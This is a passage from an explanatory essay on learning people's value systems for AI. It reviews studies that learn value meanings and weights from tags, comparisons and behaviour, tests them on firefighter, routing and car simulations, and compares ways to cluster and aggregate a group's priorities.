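The hospital study would learn a value's meaning from marks like these tags, whereas Chandak and colleagues take the tags as given and learn only the weights. Their method can't score a new treatment on autonomy until a person or a language model has tagged it.

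The estimated priorities also depend heavily on the tags. Eight physicians later tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and agreed with each other 59% of the time. When Chandak and colleagues recalculated the priorities using the new tags and the original choices, the order of the four values stayed the same for only two of the 12 language models they studied, and the top value stayed the same for six. A hospital that wanted to know its staff's priorities would therefore benefit from first agreeing on what the values mean.

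### The work that remains for people

If the hospital study succeeds, a program will write the formulas. People will still have to do most of the work that comes before.

People have to choose the criteria, and this took months of discussion with doctors. The search can't make up for a missing criterion. If nobody records whether the team respected the patient's wishes, the definition of autonomy will leave that out, however many marks the experts give.

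Experts also have to write the cases, or at least check them. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues are exploring whether ChatGPT can generate them, and expect to need expert guidance. Chandak and colleagues' experience suggests that checking will take a lot of work. Physicians reviewed 110 of their generated cases and rejected 60, often because the decision depended on clinical evidence instead of values or because the dilemma was contrived. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept, typically changing about two-fifths of the words in the descriptions they edited.

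Marking the cases also takes time, with 75 case readings in step 1, 150 in step 3 and 450 in step 4, or 675 in total. Physicians in the 2026 study each spent about an hour, unpaid, making 50 choices. At that pace, 675 readings would take 13.5 hours. The real figure is probably several times higher, because participants have to predict changes in a patient's state or mark four values for every case. That is still little time compared with months of meetings, but doctors' time is expensive, and Chandak and colleagues say that the unpaid hour limited the size of their panel. In other methods, people compare examples of behaviour instead of marking each case, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

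The approach should scale best across hospitals. A second hospital could reuse the criteria and the cases and repeat only the marking, and comparing the formulas would show whether its staff understand beneficence differently. Much less of the work carries over to a new field. Osman and colleagues are using a similar approach to help train firefighters. Most of the 13 patient criteria are irrelevant there, so somebody has to work out with the fire department what to record instead.

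## Learning a value's meaning from comparisons of behaviour

A doctor can mark a single treatment as serving beneficence or not, but a single action in a fire is harder to mark because a firefighter makes dozens of choices and each one changes what is possible afterwards. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez et al., 2026), people instead compare two whole sequences of actions and state how much better one serves a value such as professionalism. A program uses many such comparisons to learn a function that scores any action for that value. A second program then estimates from somebody's behaviour how much weight they give to each value.

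### Decisions as states, actions and rewards

The method uses a standard model of decisions made in sequence, the *Markov decision process*. It has states and actions, like the model that Sierra and colleagues use to score norms, together with two functions:

- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*
- a reward function R(s, a), which gives a number for taking action *a* in state *s*.

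"Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy earns the highest expected total reward. For a driver, the state could be the current stretch of road, the action could be the choice of the next stretch, and the reward could be the negative of the travel time.

A *multi-objective* Markov decision process has several reward functions instead of one. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use one for each value. How well a sequence τ serves value *i* is the sum of that value's rewards over the steps:

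A_i(τ) = R_i(s₀, a₀) + R_i(s₁, a₁) + … + R_i(s_n, a_n)

The agent's own reward for a step is a weighted sum of the value rewards, w₁·R₁ + … + w_m·R_m, with non-negative weights. Adding this reward up over the steps gives the sum of the A_i with the same weights, so an agent that maximises its reward is also following its value system.

Adding up step by step suits fuel consumption well. It is more awkward for a value like an even division of labour, because one more task can make the workload more even or less even, depending on who did the earlier ones. An engineer would have to include each volunteer's running total of tasks in the state.

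The paper illustrates the model with two routes and two values, efficiency (minus the travel time) and sustainability (minus the fuel used). This driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | 2 × efficiency + sustainability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the highway because it saves so much fuel, even though it is slower and efficiency has the larger weight. The result also depends on the units. If an engineer measured time in units half as long, the efficiency scores would double, the totals would become −9.2 and −9.6, and the driver would take the city route. So "twice as important" has no definite meaning until somebody fixes the scale of each value.

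### Two learning problems

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues split the work in two.

1. **Value grounding learning** finds the reward function R_i for each value. Together these make up the grounding function.
2. **Value system identification** takes those reward functions as given and finds an agent's weights.

A team can do either without the other. It could write the reward functions by hand, for instance, and learn only the weights.

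The method assumes that everyone in the society understands each value in roughly the same way and that people differ only in how much weight they give it. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption often fails, citing the two meanings of fairness from uHelp. They consider the assumption more plausible in fields such as medicine, where people largely agree on what autonomy or beneficence means.

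Learning weights and grounding values use different data. Weights come from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers rewards from demonstrated behaviour. This works less well for grounding, because people mostly demonstrate what they consider best. If a firefighter always evacuates people first, that shows that evacuating ranks above containing the fire and preparing equipment, but not which of those two is better. A program that gives advice after everyone has left the building would need to know that.

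The researchers therefore ground values by adapting *preference-based reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a reward function from comparisons between sequences. The comparisons can include mediocre and bad sequences that a sensible firefighter would not demonstrate.

### From comparisons to a reward function

To learn from a comparison, the program needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. It uses the Bradley–Terry model:

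p = exp A(τ) / (exp A(τ) + exp A(τ′)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(A(τ) − A(τ′)))

If two courses of action score 3 and 2 on safety, the first is judged safer with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. Scores of 103 and 102 also give 0.73, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.5.

Researchers usually read *p* as the chance that a somewhat inconsistent person picks the first option, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues read it as a degree of preference. Each item in their data has two sequences and a number *y* between 0 and 1. A *y* of 0.73 means that the first sequence is better by one point.

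A neural network then learns the reward function. It starts with arbitrary scores for each action in each state, adds them up over both sequences, and turns the difference into a prediction *p*. Training reduces the average of this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

(The pseudocode in the preprint leaves out the minus sign. An engineer who followed it literally would train the network to disagree with the data.)

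Here is the loss for one pair, depending on how far apart the network puts the two sequences:

| Difference in the network's scores | Loss if y = 0.73 | Loss if y = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

With *y* at 0.73, the loss is lowest when the difference is exactly 1. With *y* at 1, which is how an engineer would record the bare answer "the first is safer", the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. A bare answer therefore gives the order of the two sequences without the distance between them. This is why the researchers ask for degrees. (Many bare answers about the same pair would also reveal the distance, if 73 people in 100 chose the first.)

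People can't be expected to report that one rescue is 0.73 safer than another, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each sequence on a scale and using the ratings in the formula in place of the scores. Ratings of 4 and 2 on a five-point scale give a *y* of 0.88. The choice of scale affects the result, since the same opinion expressed as 8 and 4 on a ten-point scale gives a *y* of 0.98.

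### From behaviour to weights

The second program knows the reward function for each value and looks for weights that explain what an agent does. It uses a form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning:

1. Count how often the agent takes each action in each state.
2. Guess a set of weights and combine the value rewards into a single reward.
3. Calculate a policy for that reward. The policy gives every action some probability, and actions with a better expected future get much more.
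4. Calculate how often this policy would take each action in each state.
5. Adjust the weights to bring the two sets of counts closer together, and repeat from step 3.

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the adjustment for each value is simple:

new weight = old weight − step size × (imitation's total for the value − agent's total for the value)

Suppose a driver's trips average −6.5 on sustainability and the imitation's trips average −6.9. With a step size of 0.1, the weight of sustainability rises by 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The weights stop changing when the imitation's trips have the same average as the driver's on each value.

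Steps 3 and 4 require the transition function, which is easy to write for a road map, where turning left leads to the street on the left. In uHelp, writing it would require the same model of members' behaviour that is needed to score a proposed norm.

### The firefighter simulation

The first experiment, adapted from work on training firefighters, simulates a fire in a tall building. The five actions are evacuating people, containing the fire, suppressing it aggressively, preparing equipment and finding out more about the building. Five features describe the state: the fire's intensity, the number of people inside, whether the equipment is ready, how well the firefighter knows the situation, and the firefighter's health. These combine into 400 states.

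The two values are *professionalism*, or following good firefighting practice, and *proximity*, which here means saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions. A table of hand-written rules supplies the true rewards. Some examples:

| Action and situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contain a fire that is burning | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Evacuate people from a high-intensity fire, knowing little about it | 0.4 | 1.0 |
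| Evacuate people from a high-intensity fire, knowing it well | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Prepare equipment that isn't ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Prepare equipment that is already ready | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Any action that leaves the firefighter incapacitated | −1.0 | −1.0 |

These rules make grounding hard to learn. Preparing equipment is worth 0.5 or −1 for professionalism, depending on a single feature, and the last rule overrides all the others. No weighted sum of the features can reproduce this, so the network needs hidden layers to capture how the features interact. The comparisons also cover up to 50 actions at a time. If one sequence is two points more professional than another, the program has to infer from other comparisons which actions made the difference.

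Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs from 9,000 sequences and calculated *y* for each pair from the true rewards. The simulated firefighter acted at random 80% of the time, so the sequences included many bad decisions. The researchers repeated the training ten times.

They tested the result by checking whether the learned rewards ranked 1,000 new random pairs of sequences the same way as the true rewards, for six different weightings of the two values. They treated two sequences as tied if their scores differed by less than 0.04. The rankings agreed for 98.7% to 99.5% of pairs.

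The weights estimated with the learned reward functions were also nearly exact, with none off by more than 0.002. The imitations behaved much like the originals. An agent that put all its weight on proximity averaged 4.25 on professionalism and 3.50 on proximity, and its imitation averaged 4.24 and 3.48. The learned value systems ranked at least 99.2% of random pairs correctly.

The test conditions were very favourable. The researchers gave the program that learned the weights exact frequencies calculated from the agent's policy, which is equivalent to watching the agent forever rather than for a limited number of fires. They did not run any competing method. The closest thing to a baseline is their comparison of weights learned from the true rewards with weights learned from the learned rewards, which shows that errors in the grounding did little damage here.

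The values of *y* were also more precise than any person could make them. Differences of 8 and 10 points give a *y* of 0.9997 and 0.99995, and a human rater can't make that distinction as a simulation can. Two sequences of 50 actions can also differ by much more than 4 points, the largest difference a rater can express on a five-point scale. The published accuracy therefore doesn't show how well the method would work with ratings from real firefighters.

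The rules seem to contain a mistake. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that evacuating people is less professional when the firefighter knows little about the building. But their formula for this case is 1 − 0.2 × intensity − 0.1 × knowledge, with knowledge equal to 1 when it is good, so better knowledge lowers the score. The table above therefore gives 0.4 for the firefighter who knows little and 0.3 for the well-informed one. A program that learns from comparisons based on this formula will learn the mistake too, and will be scored as accurate for doing so.

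### Routes through Shanghai

The second experiment uses a part of Shanghai's road network that has 714 road segments. Simulated drivers travel to a fixed destination and care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The reward for sustainability is minus the fuel used, the reward for comfort is minus a discomfort penalty that is higher on fast roads, and the reward for efficiency is minus the travel time.

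Grounding is easy here because the program receives fuel, discomfort and time as its three features. To learn what sustainability means, it only has to find that fuel counts and the other two don't. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that when a reward is a weighted sum of *p* features, comparisons among *p* + 1 well-chosen sequences are enough to recover it exactly. With three features, that is four routes. They used 7,000 comparisons over 2,500 routes because in practice nobody knows in advance whether a reward has this form or which routes to choose. The learned rewards ranked all the test pairs correctly.

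The weights were harder to recover. The researchers simulated drivers with ten different sets of weights, five of which appear here in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency:

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.127, 0.695, 0.178 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |
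| 0.33, 0, 0.67 | 0.409, 0.017, 0.574 | 98.1% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.941, 0.004, 0.055 | 99.0% |

The first driver doesn't care about sustainability at all, but the program gives it about 15% of the weight. The imitation still chose the same routes as the driver from every starting point, apart from ties. Observing this driver more on the same roads would not have corrected the weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain this by the correlation between fuel and time. Each cost is a rate for the type of road multiplied by the length of the stretch, so a longer stretch takes more fuel and more time whatever its type. If the two rewards were identical on every road, a driver's total would be

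w_s · R + w_c · R_c + w_e · R = (w_s + w_e) · R + w_c · R_c

and only the sum of the weights for sustainability and efficiency would affect the choice of route. The results come close to this pattern. For the third driver in the table, the two weights add up to 0.67 in truth and 0.68 as learned, although the program moved 0.14 from one value to the other. Comfort often conflicts with speed, and its weight was never off by more than 0.08, while the weight of efficiency was off by as much as 0.22.

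The way the drivers choose probably also contributes. The simulated firefighters sometimes take their second-best action, and how often they do so shows how close the two options are, whereas the drivers always take the best route. In the example with two routes, any driver whose efficiency weight is below 0.73 (when the weights add up to 1) takes the highway every time, so a weight of 0.1 produces the same choices as a weight of 0.7. More starting points provide more choices to learn from, but each choice still only narrows the weight to a range.

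The wrong weights are good enough for predicting tomorrow's route. But if the program used them to explain the first driver's choices, it would wrongly cite a concern for the environment. The weights could also lead to poor suggestions after a change that separates fuel from time. If this driver bought an electric car, for example, the program might suggest a detour to save energy that the driver doesn't care about saving.

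### Why behaviour alone doesn't fix a meaning

In the Shanghai experiment, the program at least had the right reward functions when it looked for the weights. If it has to find both from behaviour, the problem gets much worse. Take two options and an agent who gives safety and speed a weight of 0.5 each. Now multiply every safety reward by 0.625 and every speed reward by 2.5, and change the weights to 0.8 and 0.2:

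| Option | Safety | Speed | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Safety × 0.625 | Speed × 2.5 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The totals are the same for every option, because 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5. The two agents will therefore always make the same choices, even though one is described as caring equally about safety and speed and the other as caring four times as much about safety as about speed.

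Swapping the two reward functions along with their weights is a more serious case than rescaling, because "safety" would then measure speed without any change in behaviour. Behaviour depends only on the weighted total, so any set of functions with the same weighted total fits equally well, whatever their labels.

Even the total is not fully determined. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. The paper analyses this ambiguity for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between sequences.

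*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a way to tell when this is a problem. It groups together reward functions that can't be distinguished using a given kind of data, so a program that learns from that data could end up with any function in the group. If the aim is only to find the best policy, the ambiguity is harmless as long as every function in the group has the same best policies as the true one. By this test, the weights learned in Shanghai are fine for copying the drivers' routes. But a value-aware agent also has to explain behaviour in terms of values, and the two descriptions in the table above give different explanations.

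### What comparisons for each value add

Asking people to compare options on one value at a time breaks this tie. When they judge only safety, their answers give information about R_safety that changing the weights cannot reproduce. Swapping safety and speed would then contradict their answers on any pair where one option is safer and the other is faster.

Degrees of preference also rule out the rescaled version. If X is one point safer than Y, *y* should be 0.73. Multiplying the safety rewards by 0.625 would lower the prediction to 0.65, and multiplying the speed rewards by 2.5 would raise the prediction for a one-point difference in speed from 0.73 to 0.92.

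The mathematics behind this is short. Rearranging the Bradley–Terry formula gives

log(y / (1 − y)) = A(τ) − A(τ′)

so each comparison fixes the difference between two scores. If a chain of comparisons connects all the sequences, it fixes all the differences, and the learned scores equal the true ones plus a constant. The constant is harmless because it raises every score equally. The chain is essential, though. If people compare city routes only with city routes and highways only with highways, each group can have its own constant, and the program won't know how the groups compare.

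Several things remain open even with good comparisons:

- **The relative scale of the values.** Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that a learned grounding works for every possible set of weights if it stretches all the values by the same factor. If raters use a five-point scale for safety and a ten-point scale for comfort, the factors will differ. The same can happen on identical scales, when raters are reluctant to give extreme marks for one of the values. The learned weights then partly reflect rating habits.
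- **Distances, if people only state which option is better.** The order of the options survives, but the program can stretch one value relative to another, and the tie between 0.5/0.5 and 0.8/0.2 may return.
- **Sequences outside the data.** The result about the constant covers only the sequences that people compared. For anything else, the program depends on how the network generalises.
- **Features that occur together.** If the most crowded buildings in the examples also have the fiercest fires, a program may link a value to the wrong one of the two. The researchers warn about such accidental correlations and recommend collecting data with care.

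### What people still have to supply

The method replaces the writing of formulas, but a good deal of handwork surrounds it. People still provide the list of value labels.

An engineer also has to choose the features of the state. Both experiments avoid the usual difficulty because the features contain everything that the true rewards depend on, and in the Shanghai one they are practically the values themselves. A real fire department would face the hospital's problem of missing criteria, for instance if no feature recorded whether a colleague was trapped inside.

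A firefighter would need about 167 hours to compare 10,000 pairs of behaviours at one minute per pair, and each pair can involve reading through 100 actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues recognise that the need for human experts limits the amount of training data, but they report no results for smaller datasets, so it's unclear how many comparisons the method needs. They suggest *active learning*, in which the program picks the comparisons it would learn most from. They think the observations of behaviour should be easier to collect.

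Finally, people supply the assumption that agents choose by a weighted sum of their values. Some quite ordinary preferences don't fit it. Suppose three routes have these scores:

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | −1 | −5 |
| Green | −5 | −1 |
| Balanced | −3.2 | −3.2 |

The balanced route scores −3.2 under any weights, and at least one of the fast and green routes always scores −3 or higher. No weights can therefore explain a driver who takes the balanced route every day because it isn't terrible in any respect. The model also can't represent people who oppose a value, since weights can't be negative.

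The researchers have considered replacing the weighted sum with a neural network, but this would make the value system much harder to read. They would prefer weights that depend on the context, so that a driver might favour efficiency in general and sustainability in densely populated areas. Even in the present model, only the weights are readable. The network that defines professionalism has more than 10,000 adjustable numbers, although the rules it imitates fit on half a page.

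The model also assumes that values determine choices, and that habits, needs and other motives only break ties. A parent who detours past the school every morning would therefore appear to care little about efficiency.

Neither experiment used human data. The road map is real, but the drivers, the firefighters and all the comparisons came from formulas. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues report that they have tested a similar method on a real dataset of one-off choices, using only statements about which option was better. They say experiments with real sequences of decisions are still to come. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* extends the approach to groups whose members have different value systems.

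## Learning the priorities of people who disagree

A norm in uHelp applies to every member, including those who care most about fairness and those who just want help quickly. The method in the previous section can learn each member's weights separately, but a community of 30 must still decide how to use the 30 sets of weights.

A designer also has to decide whether to assume that people differ only in how they weight values, or also in what they mean by each value. The first assumption is simpler. Under the second, two people who both put fairness first can still disagree about which of two norms is fairer. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* assumes shared meanings, like the method in the previous section, and argues that comparing people's value systems requires them. If one person gives fairness a weight of 0.7 and another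 gives it 0.4, but they measure fairness differently, the weights don't show who cares more about the same thing.

### Averaging or splitting

Suppose Ana and Ben agree on how safe and how fast three routes are. Ana gives safety a weight of 0.9 and speed a weight of 0.1, and Ben reverses those weights.

| Route | Safety | Speed | Ana's total | Ben's total | Total with averaged weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
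| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A program that averages Ana's and Ben's weights chooses C, which is the second choice of both. A program that puts them in separate clusters recommends A to Ana and B to Ben, and each gets 0.9 instead of 0.6.

Two clusters are better for a navigation app, because Ana's route doesn't affect Ben's. But if they share a car, or their town can afford to build only one of the three roads, they need a single answer. C is then a good choice, since A or B would leave one of them with 0.1. uHelp involves both kinds of decision. A norm about who may post requests has to be the same for everyone, but the app could sort offers differently for each member.

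The clusters are useful even when a group needs a single answer, because a policymaker who sees only the average can't tell this town from one where everybody cares equally about safety and speed. The weights average 0.5 and 0.5 in both towns, but in the second, C would be everyone's first choice.

### One meaning, several sets of priorities

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) introduced a way to learn such clusters for one-off choices. The 2026 paper extends it to sequences of decisions with an algorithm called SVSL-P, which learns three things:

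- one reward function per value, shared by the whole society
- a small number of weight sets, with each person assigned to one of them
- a policy for each weight set, which shows how an agent with those priorities should behave.

People compare pairs of behaviours. For each pair they state which is better overall and which serves each value better, or that the two are equal. They don't say how much better, so the program treats every "the first is better" as a preference of 0.9, which corresponds to a difference of about 2.2 points between the behaviours, whether the person found the first slightly better or much better.

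The algorithm works like this:

1. Make a first guess from an existing set of comparisons. The program assigns each person to the cluster whose weights best reproduce their overall answers, then adjusts the weights and reward functions to fit the answers better. It repeats this, with occasional random changes so that it doesn't get stuck, until its accuracy on overall answers and on each value reaches 85%.
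2. Pick one cluster's weights, act on them in a simulated environment, and record what happens.
3. Every few hundred steps, show a random group of people pairs of recorded behaviours and ask the same questions.
4. Assign people to clusters and adjust the weights and reward functions again, using the new answers.
5. Improve the policy, then return to step 2. A single network takes a set of weights as input and chooses actions to suit them, so the program gets each cluster's policy by entering that cluster's weights.

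Step 3 matters because the original comparisons may not include the kinds of behaviour the learned policies produce. A reward function can rank the original examples correctly and still give a high score to strange behaviour that nobody has judged.

When the answers about individual values and the overall answers would change a reward function in different ways, the program gives priority to the answers about individual values. Otherwise it might distort "safety" to mean whatever best predicts people's choices.

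### How many clusters

The program doesn't know in advance how many clusters a society has. It uses a measure called *discordance*, the share of pairs that two rankings order differently, to define three scores:

- *Coherence* is 1 minus the average discordance between the shared definition of a value and each person's own answers about that value.
- *Representativeness* is 1 minus the average discordance between each person's overall answers and the ranking of their cluster.
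- *Conciseness* is the discordance between the two most similar clusters.

The program tries to get coherence as high as possible and, subject to that, to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness)

More clusters usually fit people better, but they also tend to be more alike. The formula is a variant of the Ray–Turi index, which divides by conciseness alone. The researchers added the 1 because conciseness is often close to zero and because they care more about representing people well. This makes a big difference to the result. For two invented solutions:

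| Clusters | Representativeness | Conciseness | Original index | With the added 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.029 |

Lower scores are better, so the best solution has three clusters under the original index and five under the modified one. With the added 1, a solution that represents everyone perfectly scores zero even if some of its clusters are almost identical.

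Two other rules therefore limit the number of clusters. The engineer sets a maximum, which was 10 for one test society and 15 for the other. The program merges any two clusters whose weights differ by less than 0.05 for every value. The researchers acknowledge that the algorithm doesn't always find the smallest number of clusters.

### The simulated societies

The first test uses the firefighter simulation from the previous section, where the values are professionalism and proximity. The society has 15 simulated people, three for each of five value systems. In the second test, a car drives through a grid of roads. The values are achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumps). This society has 28 people with 14 value systems.

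The researchers compared SVSL-P with two other methods. SVSL, the earlier clustering method, learns only from the existing comparisons. PbMORL also collects new comparisons as it learns, but it has no clustering step, so the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights and matched each person to the set that fit best. They ran every method ten times. They also trained a policy on the true rewards, to show how well an agent could do if it didn't have to learn what the values meant.

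| Test | Method | Representativeness | Coherence for the worst-learned value | Largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighters | SVSL | 0.915 | 0.858 | 46.65 |
| | PbMORL | 0.922 | 0.863 | 1.24 |
| | SVSL-P | 0.968 | 0.951 | 0.17 |
| Car | SVSL | 0.771 | 0.628 | 18.56 |
| | PbMORL | 0.890 | 0.649 | 1.78 |
| | SVSL-P | 0.908 | 0.748 | 1.52 |

The last column gives the most that a person with any set of weights could lose by having to use one of the clusters' policies instead of the best policy for those weights. This loss is very high for SVSL, which shows how much the new comparisons in step 3 help. SVSL-P's loss is clearly lower than PbMORL's for the firefighters but only slightly lower for the car, where both methods' losses varied a lot between runs.

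The firefighter society had five true value systems, and SVSL-P found four clusters in eight runs and five in the other two. It described the 14 value systems in the car society with four to six clusters. Different weights can lead to nearly the same preferences, so finding fewer clusters than value systems isn't necessarily a mistake. The reverse also happened, with two clusters producing the same behaviour. About 47% of SVSL-P's firefighter clusters had a policy exactly on the true Pareto front, compared with 41% for PbMORL.

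More worryingly, the learned definition of comfort contradicted people's answers on about a quarter of the pairs, even though everyone in the simulation defined comfort the same way. Yet the clusters reproduced 91% of overall preferences. So a program can predict people's choices fairly well with an inaccurate definition of one of the values behind them, and an explanation that mentioned comfort would often be wrong.

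The method also requires a very large number of answers. With the published settings for the firefighters, the program consults 11 people about 300 pairs each every 500 steps, for 200,000 steps. That makes 1.32 million judgements, or 88,000 per person, which would take each person almost 1,500 hours at one minute per pair. The researchers describe their feedback as less demanding than PbMORL's because people answer only for their own priorities, which makes the questions easier. They acknowledge that real applications will need far fewer questions.

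### Priorities from choices and written reasons

In a public consultation, people make a few choices and perhaps write a sentence about each. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) estimates each person's priorities from this limited information. It uses a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, in which 1,376 people each divided 100 points among six policy options. Participants could also explain why they gave points to an option, and 876 wrote at least one explanation.

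People can make the same choice for different reasons. Somebody who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both or neither. Suppose a participant gives 70 points to a solar subsidy, which earlier annotation has linked to sustainability and economic efficiency, and 30 points to an option linked to preserving the landscape. A simple program that uses only these choices would give sustainability and efficiency 70 each and landscape 30, even though the participant's only comment on the subsidy is that it would lower their bills.

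Liscio and colleagues compare five ways to estimate priorities. One uses only choices, one uses only the written reasons, and three combine them and give the reasons precedence when the two conflict. In the solar example, a program could drop the link between the subsidy and sustainability for this participant, which leaves efficiency with 70, landscape with 30 and sustainability with 0. They give reasons precedence based on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that valuing something partly means treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a value influenced the decision, it should therefore appear in the person's reasons.

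The researchers compared the estimates with those of human evaluators and found that addressing conflicts between participants' choices and their written reasons improved the estimates. This is good evidence that the written reasons help. But the evaluators were also estimating other people's priorities, so the test doesn't show that participants would agree with the estimates of their own priorities.

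I doubt that reasons should always take precedence, though.

A participant who praises sustainability but gives every point to the cheapest option may have praised it only because that sounded respectable. The choices of the 500 people who gave no reasons are the only evidence of their priorities.

A conflict between a participant's choices and reasons can also mean that the language model has misread the reasons. Liscio and colleagues therefore propose questioning the participants whose choices and reasons differ most in the priorities they suggest. The answers are used to correct the model, and participants can change their choices or add reasons. The test used existing annotations in place of participants' answers. Choosing whom to ask this way did not work substantially better than standard ways of choosing which examples to label.

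### One value system for everybody

When a group needs a single set of priorities, someone has to combine the individual ones. Lera-Leri and colleagues developed a method for this, which Liscio and colleagues described in 2023 as the only work they knew of that explicitly addressed the aggregation of values. It looks for a consensus close to everyone's value system, and the designer chooses how to measure closeness. For a single weight, the program looks for the number *x* that minimises

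|x − w₁|^p + |x − w₂|^p + … + |x − w_n|^p

where w₁ to w_n are the members' weights. At *p* = 1, the utilitarian end, the consensus has the smallest total distance from the members. As *p* grows, the largest distance counts for more and more, until at the egalitarian end only the member who is furthest away matters.

Take five uHelp members who give fairness weights of 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.2. The last member can also exaggerate and report 0:

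| What the consensus minimises | Honest answers | Last member reports 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total distance (*p* = 1) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Total squared distance (*p* = 2) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Largest distance (very large *p*) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The utilitarian consensus ignores how far it is from the most distant member. If 51 people in a town of 100 gave fairness 0.9 and the other 49 gave it 0.1, the utilitarian consensus would be 0.9. The egalitarian consensus protects the minority, but it also rewards members who exaggerate. Liscio and colleagues warn that a single false report can change it significantly.

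An egalitarian set of weights doesn't guarantee an egalitarian decision. Suppose route C scored only 0.4 for both safety and speed. Ana and Ben's egalitarian weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give A and B a total of 0.5 each, and C only 0.4. The program would choose A or B and leave either Ana or Ben with 0.1, when C would give them 0.4 each. No other weights would make it choose C, because at least one of A and B always has a total of 0.5 or more.

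A group can avoid this by comparing what each member gets from each option. It could choose the option with the highest sum of the members' totals, the highest product or the best result for the worst-off member:

| C's score on both values | Highest sum | Highest product | Best for the worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | C | C | C |
| 0.4 | A or B | C | C |
| 0.2 | A or B | A or B | C |

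*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls summing the default way to aggregate values and argues that multiplying, which gives the Nash product, is more intuitive. The two rules often agree, and in one large set of everyday moral dilemmas they differed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases, or about 1.5%.

### When people mean different things

All of this is harder when people disagree about what a value means. In uHelp, the single parents understood fairness as give and take, while the older people's community understood it as an even workload. An engineer might run SVSL-P on both communities together, with "fairness" as one value.

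The program would have to learn one reward function for fairness. If the communities were the same size and disagreed about which behaviour was fairer in 40% of pairs, even the best shared function would be wrong for half the people on those pairs, so its coherence could not exceed 0.8. If one community were larger, the program could raise coherence by matching that community's judgments where the two disagreed.

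The weights would then be wrong too. In the example from the first section, the single parents prefer option A to option B because A is fairer by their definition. If fairness is measured by even workload instead, A scores 0.3 for fairness and 0.4 for speed, and B scores 0.8 and 0.9. B is better on both values, so no weights can explain their preference. In other cases, the program could fit the parents' choices by giving fairness a low weight, and they would appear not to care about the value they had raised themselves.

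An engineer should treat low coherence as a warning, but can't tell the cause from it alone. For example, comfort had a coherence of 0.748 in a society where everyone agreed about its meaning. The engineer can learn more by giving members of both communities the same pairs and comparing their answers. If people agree within each community but not between them, the communities probably mean different things.

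The engineer could then replace "fairness" with two values, "reciprocity" and "even workload". The single parents would give most of their weight to reciprocity and the older people's community to even workload, and the shared-meaning assumption would hold again. Osman and d'Inverno take a similar approach, keeping both meanings in one taxonomy and letting each community set its own importances. Splitting the value works only after somebody has noticed the two meanings, and each added value requires another question about every pair.

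Another option is to learn a separate reward function for each group, which the 2026 paper leaves to future work. This would suit communities that run separate copies of uHelp, but communities that share norms would still need a way to compare their priorities.

The simulations can't show how much the assumption matters in practice, because the researchers gave everyone in each society the same definitions.

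### Combining whole taxonomies

Osman and d'Inverno let every person hold their own value taxonomy, so a community that wants a collective one may have to combine taxonomies that differ in their concepts and conditions as well as their importances. They illustrate part of this with three imaginary single parents, using Lera-Leri and colleagues' method to combine the importances that the parents give to each condition. The program then works out the importances of the concepts above those conditions.

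The order of those two steps matters. Suppose three members rate two conditions under one concept, and each member's importance for the concept is the mean of the two:

| Member | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
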